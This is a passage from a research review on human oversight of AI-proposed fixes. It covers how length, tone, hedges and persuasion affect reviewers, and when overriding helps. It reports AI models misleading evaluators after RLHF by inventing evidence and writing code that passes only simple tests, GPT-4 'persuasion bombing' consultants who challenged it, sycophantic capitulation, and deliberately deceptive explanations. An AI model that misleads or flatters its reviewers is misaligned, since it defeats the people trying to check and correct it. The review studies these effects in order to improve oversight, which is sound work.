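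A reviewer who loses little from a bad fix is in the same position as the students with little at stake. The checking rule predicts that such a reviewer won't check the fix, and the two-route theory suggests that length and polish will then have the most influence.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which people describe the influence of polished writing. Nineteen people wrote a statement about social media with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had set the assistant to suggest either favourable or critical text. Right afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. One called the assistant's writing "very superior", "whether it's negative or positive". Another thought the vocabulary and sentences sounded like those of someone who had researched the topic,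 and added, "that's why I kinda started believing in it".

Accepting a sentence because it is well written makes sense when the aim is a well-written statement, but it doesn't make sense to infer expertise from the writing, since the assistant wrote just as smoothly for the opposite view. The participants also felt in full control because they could edit or delete what they had accepted. Reviewers who can refuse a proposed fix may feel the same.

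People may not know which cues affect them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 79% of participants said they judged posts by writing style and 61% by formatting, but only 26% by length. Experiments find that length has a larger effect than these self-reports suggest.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

The main evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 Americans language models' answers to exam or trivia questions, along with the models' explanations. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants.

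They compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. If someone gives each answer in a set a 90% chance of being right but only 60% are, the calibration error for that set is 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Someone who gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

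| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The models' confidence helped indicate which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached the people who read the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

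In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any, and the evidence favoured no real difference.

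The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more reliable answers would have overestimated the models' accuracy even if style had no influence. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the researchers spread the long and short versions evenly over the same questions.

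Length may not always have this effect. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did best with step-by-step explanations rather than the longest format, but the formats differed in content as well as length. Steyvers's participants mostly lacked the knowledge to use the additional content, which left them with length as a cue.

### When expressions of doubt help

The second set of experiments also varied how sure the model sounded. Explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People's confidence followed the wording closely for all three models.

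Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree:

- low model confidence, with "I am not sure"
- medium model confidence, with "I am somewhat sure"
- high model confidence, with "I am sure"

In these ratings, both gaps were narrower than with the models' ordinary explanations. People's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

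Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. They generally didn't know the subject, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The warning could be more useful in review, where someone who doubts a fix has options the quiz did not offer, such as asking a colleague or running a test.

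*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges in a task closer to approving an action. It used recordings of earlier sessions in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place, without seeing the AI's board, and the AI then reported what it had done. In the study, 210 people in Britain took the instructor's position and said whether they would accept each move or respond in another way, such as undoing it or asking for an explanation. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's message.

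| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
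| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

Participants were rubber-stamping when they saw the original messages. The AI often described its piece vaguely or repeated the instruction, which gave them nothing to compare. A precise description added about five words and raised discrimination by about 21 points. The gain came from the content, and a repair system could be similarly precise by naming the exact server, file or power line it will change.

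Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the right answers, put them on wrong moves. Real systems don't have those answers. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the same hedges appeared, participants became more suspicious of right moves than of wrong ones, and their ability to tell the two apart fell to less than half of what it had been with the description alone.

This result probably differs from Steyvers's because of how well the models' hedges tracked their errors. The models in the quiz had an AUC of about 0.75, so their hedges fairly often marked real errors. On the puzzle moves, the model's AUC was 0.5, so its hedges were in effect random warnings. Before letting a system express doubt, an organisation can check whether its past suggestions with hedges were wrong more often than those without. Participants in the puzzle study only stated what they would do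 and faced no consequences for a wrong move, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge is large.

Where a system marks uncertainty in its answers also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty at the level of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking it at the level of relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the markings instead of checking independently. Even a plain verbal label can mislead, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, according to earlier research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

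### Confident tone and faulty reasoning

Tone can also change how closely people examine an argument. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 online workers an image, a short moral scenario and an AI's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

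Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system barely changed, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

It is less clear that the confident tone made people worse at finding errors. These averages appear to include the sound texts, because they are close to the average over all four kinds of reasoning (about 48%) and well below the average over the three faulty kinds (about 58%). So a confident tone may have made people less ready to report an error, whether or not the text contained one, without reducing their ability to spot errors.

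The kind of error affected detection more than the tone did. Participants caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. When Park and colleagues examined the ordinary output of six AI models, missing steps were also the most common flaw. A proposed repair might, for example, give no evidence that the fault came from the stated cause rather than another.

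Noticing bad logic also gives people some protection against deliberate deception. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 observations from 589 people who judged whether news headlines were true. Deceptive AI explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong AI labels without explanations did. The effect was weaker when an explanation's reasons did not support its conclusion, because people found such explanations less credible.

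Danry and colleagues conclude that schools and others should teach people to recognise invalid arguments. Such training might help, but the experiment did not test it. It would also not protect people from valid arguments with false premises. If an AI justifies replacing a disk by citing an invented log entry that shows a disk failure, the conclusion follows from the premise, and a reviewer could find the error only by checking the real log.

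Style can make advice seem safer even when the recommendation is the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a professional planner or an online community, keeping the recommendation and main reasons the same. Compared with the AI style, the planner's measured tone raised ratings of the message's clarity, reasoning and fit by a third of a standard deviation, and lowered concern about harm or misleading content by a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also varied the stated source independently of the style. Labelling advice as expert made the source seem more knowledgeable, but labels had fewer effects than style did. Some content still varied with style. Independent readers found possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets of advice, mostly in the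 community versions.

These were ratings, which don't always predict decisions. In an experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people found AI advisers more convincing than human ones but made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody.

The most consistent effect of style is that stated doubt lowers confidence or acceptance. It appeared with all three of Steyvers's models and again in the puzzle study. Confident wording has a less consistent effect. "I am sure" raised confidence in the quiz, but confident adverbs did not change trust in the moral scenarios. Marusich and colleagues also found that extremely persuasive language increased agreement no more than neutral language did. Few experiments seem to have varied formatting alone, so there is little evidence of how much bullet points or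 headings affect a reviewer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) refers to research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

### Why training can reward convincing text

Convincing style may be partly a product of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. The aim is good answers, but the training rewards answers that people approve of. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, and *r* and *w* are the rates at which raters approve right and wrong ones, then

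approval rate = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *w*

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, and let *r* and *w* be the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve. Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises the overall approval rate by *r* − *w* points, which is the raters' discrimination. Raising approval of wrong answers by one point raises the overall rate by 1 − *a* points. For example, if half the answers are right and raters approve 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a ten-point increase in accuracy adds three points to the overall rate, while a ten-point increase in approval of wrong answers adds five. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, greater accuracy doesn't raise the approval rate.

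*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested for this effect in two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. The 45 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and those judging programs could run their own tests. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
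|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, a model of how people judged such answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, a model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved accuracy. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and defended them with more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

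Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. They estimate that at least 86% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that issued the rewards was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the formula, *r* and *w* would be nearly equal for such a judge, and training could do little to improve accuracy.

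They repeated the version based on general user preferences with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they restored the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full passages accounted for most of the improvement.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that products trained on users' feedback have done so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this concern with a theoretical account of how preference data can make a model more likely to agree with its users. Wen's evaluators did approve more wrong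 answers from the trained models, but the experiment is weak evidence that well-run training usually produces such models.

The same reasoning applies to a company that trains a repair system on its reviewers' approvals. If those reviewers are rubber-stamping, their approvals contain almost no information about which fixes work, and the system can gain more from a better-sounding rationale than from a better repair. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A company could come close to this for software patches by rewarding fixes that pass a thorough set of hidden tests, but there is no such easy test for preventive repairs to a power grid.

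## What happens when the reviewer questions the machine

A reviewer who doubts a suggestion can ask the system to justify it. This often works with a colleague, because an engineer who hears "Are you sure it's the memory?" may go back and look at the server. A language model can do the same only if it has tools for inspecting the server. Otherwise it can only write more text from the information it already has, and that text may defend or withdraw the suggestion whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

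### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied such exchanges at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

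When consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 kept its conclusion and argued for it harder. At first it added statistics that supported its original answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and openness. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to partnership with the user. The researchers call this persuasion bombing. The apologies may be the most misleading part, since they can suggest that the model has reconsidered.

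Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI, a training company, also gives 244 and says they made 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's output. The figures would fit together if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them made the 132 attempts. Walsh does describe the 72 as people who tried to validate the output. The prompts may then come from all 244 consultants, or about 18 per person instead of 60. None of the three accounts confirms this reading. If it is correct, the evidence comes from 72 people who challenged the output fewer than two times each on average.

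The study describes conversations and has no randomised comparison, so it can't show how much GPT-4's replies changed the consultants' final recommendations. It is also hard to know whether GPT-4 defended its answers more strongly because the consultants pushed harder. People stop arguing once they are satisfied, so the longest conversations will tend to be those in which GPT-4 had not changed its position.

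Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, doubts that the business case had a single correct answer, and says a student might also defend an answer against a professor's judgement. If he is right, some of what the researchers call persuasion was a fair defence of a reasonable answer. He also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a current model. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated long conversations with language models that were not told to persuade, and found more persuasive techniques in their replies than in Reddit users' replies on the same topics. The models mostly persuaded by giving information, which resembles GPT-4's first response to a challenge. It is less clear whether newer models also hold on to their conclusions, because other tests show them abandoning correct answers.

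Many reviewers may not push back at all. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a partner they believed to be either a person or an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. They saw little point in arguing because they assumed an AI's position was fixed.

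### Models that give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when independent judgement would serve them better. A sycophantic repair assistant might correctly diagnose a memory shortage, then agree that the network is at fault as soon as the reviewer says so.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by having it answer factual questions and then having a simulated user repeatedly argue for an incorrect or alternative answer. Under this pressure, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time with its ordinary settings. Accuracy was 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy before agreement and told it to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and 8.7% when they told it to agree with the user.

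A developer's instructions to a model can therefore strongly affect whether it keeps its answer when questioned. But people who talked to the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. An organisation that chooses a repair assistant by its reviewers' ratings could end up with one that backs down too easily.

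Larger models have the same weakness to some degree. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged 15 models that had answered climate questions correctly. After repeated pressure, every model adopted some of the user's errors.

In the conversations analysed in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), emotion and personal stories were the human tactics most likely to shift the model's stance. A reviewer who describes a bad experience with a similar fix could therefore get a model to withdraw a good fix without giving it any relevant facts.

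### What a reply to a challenge is worth

A reviewer can treat a model's reply to a challenge the same way as a rationale. The reply should raise their confidence only if it is more likely to follow a right suggestion than a wrong one. If a model defends every suggestion, or withdraws every one, its replies don't help the reviewer tell which suggestions are wrong. If GPT-4 escalated after all 132 challenges, as Skills4Good AI reports, its firmness could not have helped any of the consultants judge whether it was right.

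Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions, 800 of them right, and the reviewer challenges them all. The model withdraws 40% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Reply to the challenge | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Chance that the suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stands firm | 480 | 100 | 83% |
| Model gives way | 320 | 100 | 76% |

The reviewer began 80% sure that the fix was good and learns very little from whether the model withdraws it or stands by it. A reviewer who rejects every fix the model withdraws will reject 100 bad fixes and 320 good ones, and will still approve the other 100 bad ones.

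When a model rarely concedes, a concession can be strong evidence that its answer is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed language models to argue for an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The models conceded in 8% of conversations about wrong answers and in only one of 1,467 about right ones, so a concession almost always meant that the answer was wrong. But in the other 92% of conversations about wrong answers, the models defended the answer to the end, so a reviewer who was 80% sure of an answer should be only about 81% sure after a model stands by it.

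Nearly half of the concessions were about one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and the wrong answer is very hard to defend. The models could also have answered the questions correctly without their instructions, whereas a repair system that has reached a wrong diagnosis by itself may have no better answer to give.

### Learning whom to trust

A reviewer who learns so little from a single conversation might still learn over time whether a system deserves trust. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. For example, they chose whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

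In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth and last, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer. Participants who got feedback had seen the correct answer after each earlier question.

| Participant's original answer | Form of advice | Feedback | Switched, helpful adviser | Switched, unhelpful adviser |
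|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Sure, and right | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure, and right | One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The results for unsure participants come from two experiments with 123 and 128 psychology students, run at different times. The other results come from a third experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to conditions. The adviser in all three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

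Participants who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser was as persuasive as the helpful one, and the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance. Jones and colleagues had expected people to notice contradictions or other signs of unreliability even without feedback, but participants' final choices about whose advice to follow did not reflect this.

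In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. So they resisted about half of the false claims but did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to judge the adviser without outside confirmation.

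Even people who recognised that an adviser was bad sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still followed it on the last question. They also thought it about as likely that the adviser had made honest errors as that someone had told it to mislead them. A reviewer who mistakes deliberate sabotage for a series of errors might report a bug when the system needs to be shut down.

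The 67% figure is a failure rate, though it is easy to misread as a success. In that experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the last question, and participants had been 95% sure of the right answer on average. Two thirds of those who had learned that the adviser was reliable gave up a correct answer on its advice. Deferring to it was still a sensible policy, because it had been right four times out of four, while participants across the experiments were wrong on 45% of the answers they felt at least 90% sure of. But a repair system that is right 98% of the time has a record much closer to the helpful adviser's than to the unhelpful one's. Feedback would help reviewers reject a bad system, but it could also make them more likely to accept the rare bad fix from a good one.

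Participants also trusted the adviser before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, with GPT-5, 83% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer in the first conversation. A good record could raise that figure only a little, so people mostly learned from feedback when to trust the adviser less.

### Conversations, hints and human advisers

The hints in the third experiment named an answer as correct but gave no reasons, and participants could not ask questions. Overall, 17% of participants followed the hint on the last question, compared with 42% who followed the adviser after a conversation. All of this advice was wrong, so being able to question the adviser made people much more likely to accept a mistake. The number of messages had no clear relation to whether people switched answers, except in the second experiment, where longer conversations were associated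 with slightly less persuasion.

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. On the last question, people followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

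These human advisers were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, so their explanations may have undermined a good record. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer would trust an AI more than an experienced colleague.

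*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems still persuaded people more. After training with a coaching tool, the experts matched an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply and how fast. This suggests that GPT-4's many statistics mattered more than its flattery in the consulting study.

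Flattery may still make an adviser more persuasive. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics in their study's conversations and found that when the adviser's opening message contained flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high. For an adviser that otherwise persuades half of its listeners, that corresponds to persuading about 71%. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the adviser may partly have been responding to people who already seemed receptive. GPT-5 was also very persuasive even though it flattered far less than GPT-4.5.

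People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. The adviser's success rate was about four percentage points lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. People who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this result may not apply to reviewers with real expertise.

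### A weak advantage for the truth

Jones and colleagues found that people who discussed a question with a model were only slightly less likely to adopt its answer when it was wrong, which suggests that questioning a machine is a weak safeguard. They pooled the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. People switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

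The advantage was about one point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. People who are unsure have less knowledge to help them spot a false claim, but they also have the most reason to ask for an explanation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with 3,996 Americans who discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage.

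Even the ten points may overstate the protection for reviewers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the right answer was generally the one the model would have given without instructions, and they note that models may argue better for answers they would give anyway. When a repair system's diagnosis is wrong, the answer it would give anyway is the wrong one, so the advantage could disappear or even reverse.

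### Fixes whose results come late or never

Participants with feedback learned the right answer within minutes, and nobody could dispute it. Jones and colleagues expect such feedback to be unusual outside the laboratory, where results may come late, depend on many other causes or never become clear. Repairs have all of these problems. If 2% of suggestions are wrong and someone later establishes the result of one suggestion in ten, a reviewer will learn of an average of one wrong suggestion for every 500 reviewed, whereas participants with an unhelpful adviser learned of four in a row.

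Some feedback on repairs is worse than none, because a needless preventive repair seems to have worked when no failure follows. A reviewer who sees this repeatedly is in much the same position as a participant who was told that the adviser had always been right, whatever the system's real record. The experiments did not include misleading feedback, but they suggest that it would increase trust in the systems that least deserve it.

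The amount of feedback also varies between kinds of repair. A restart either brings a website back or doesn't, so reviewers can soon learn how good the system is at choosing restarts. They may then trust its preventive repairs too, despite having learned almost nothing about them. An organisation could reduce this risk by keeping separate records for each kind of repair and marking unverified results as unknown.

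### Why the check should happen outside the conversation

Walsh reports that Randazzo's team advises people to check facts outside the chat and to ask the model for neutral, academic replies instead of confident stories. The team also recommends using separate AI models to criticise the first one's output.

In the earlier example, a website's security certificate has expired, but the assistant blames a lack of memory. The reviewer asks whether the certificate could be at fault. A model that defends its answers may produce more figures on memory use, while a sycophantic one may agree at once, as it would have if the reviewer had blamed the network. The certificate's expiry date doesn't depend on how the reviewer words the question, and checking it takes less time than arguing with the assistant.

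An outside check also gives the reviewer some of the quick feedback that participants needed to recognise a bad adviser, although this works slowly when errors are rare.

Better instructions can make the conversation more reliable. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and in Naveed and Fain's tests, accuracy-first instructions made the model much harder to talk out of a right answer. But such instructions can't correct a diagnosis if the model has no information that would cast doubt on it. In the example, they might stop the assistant from inventing evidence about memory, but it still can't discover that the certificate has expired if it has no access to the certificate.

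Neither the consulting study nor the experiments by Jones and colleagues compared people who checked outside the conversation with people who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Outside checks also take effort, and a reviewer with little to lose from a bad fix may skip them. Questions to the system can still reduce that effort. For example, a reviewer can ask "Which log entry would show that this diagnosis is wrong?" and then look up that entry. Asking "Are you sure?" only prompts the model to defend or abandon its answer.

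## Who overrides, when, and whether overriding helps

A reviewer who doubts a suggestion can override it by refusing it or replacing it. Reviewers can reject good fixes as well as bad ones, so overrides don't necessarily show that review is working, though organisations may take them as a sign that it is. As a system improves, it proposes more good fixes, which gives reviewers more chances to reject one by mistake.

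### The arithmetic of overrides

An override corrects a mistake only if the suggested fix was wrong and the replacement is right. Replacing a right fix with a wrong one introduces an error.

Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions and 80 are right. A reviewer corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones but replaces 12 of the 80 right ones with something wrong. The final number of right answers is 80 + 10 − 12 = 78, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78% even though the reviewer corrected half of the system's mistakes. In general,

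change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *f* − *a* · *s*

where *a* is the share of suggestions that are right, *f* is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer spoils. In the example, *f* is 50% and *s* is 15%. Overriding raises accuracy only if *f* / *s* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). The table applies the same reviewer to systems of different quality.

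| Suggestions that are right | How many times larger than *s* must *f* be? | Accuracy after this reviewer's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 71% |
| 80% | 4 | 78% |
| 95% | 19 | 83% |
| 98% | 49 | 84% |

This reviewer adds 11 percentage points to the weakest system and subtracts almost 14 from the strongest. Real reviewers may learn to override a good system less often, which lowers *s*. A better system's errors may also be harder to spot, which lowers *f*.

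Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some do more harm than others. If accepting a bad fix loses the organisation $10,000 and overriding a good one loses $1,000, the reviewer in the first example saves $100,000 and loses $12,000. The organisation should keep that reviewer despite the lower accuracy. But if leaving a fault untreated does more harm than a wrong repair, the same overrides could be very expensive.

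People do sometimes override at a loss, as participants in the quiz by Steyvers and colleagues did when they departed from the model's answers.

### Wrong marks in plain view

Reviewers should find it easiest to correct an error when the right answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the rest saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. No AI took part, so any difference between the colleague and AI groups comes from the label.

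The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' final marks were from the correct one. A teacher who kept the suggested mark would be three points away.

| Suggested mark | Correct mark | Distance, "colleague" label | Distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers let harsh marks stand more readily when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. Goulas et al. put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label, after adjusting for teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. The unadjusted difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

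The label mattered less than the teachers' overall failure to correct the marks. Even with a checklist and a mark attributed to a human colleague, their final marks were almost one and a half points away from the correct one. They also did worse with lenient marks than with harsh ones under either label. Some may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10, in which case the suggestion only partly explains the error. The teachers had little at stake, since the researchers rewarded each completed survey with a €0.50 donation to charity.

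It is unclear why teachers accepted harshness more readily from an AI than from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers took strictness as a sign of a competent system, but teachers in their study rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that choice. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

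The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, so this evidence doesn't justify a school choosing its reviewers by age or subject. But it gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes someone better at checking it.

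The screeners at MIT Solve also followed written rationales most readily when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Reviewers in general may therefore accept strict recommendations too easily, but neither experiment involved fixes. A system that proposes isolating a server might seem rigorous, or it might seem reckless because isolation interrupts the business.

Because the experiment used only a label, its results depend on what people think of AI, which can change, and not on the quality of any particular model. On average, these teachers were neutral about whether AI could grade fairly, and people might defer more to a system with a stronger reputation.

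### Hiring recommendations with no obvious error

Some suggestions look reasonable individually, and the error is visible only across many of them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied this with 528 Americans who screened job applicants online. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four had about equally good résumés. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him.

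The first round had no recommendations. In later rounds, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had written and presented as an AI's. Some favoured neither group. Others favoured one group, either moderately, at rates based on tests of three real language models, or severely, by recommending both of its candidates and neither of the other group's. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

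| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
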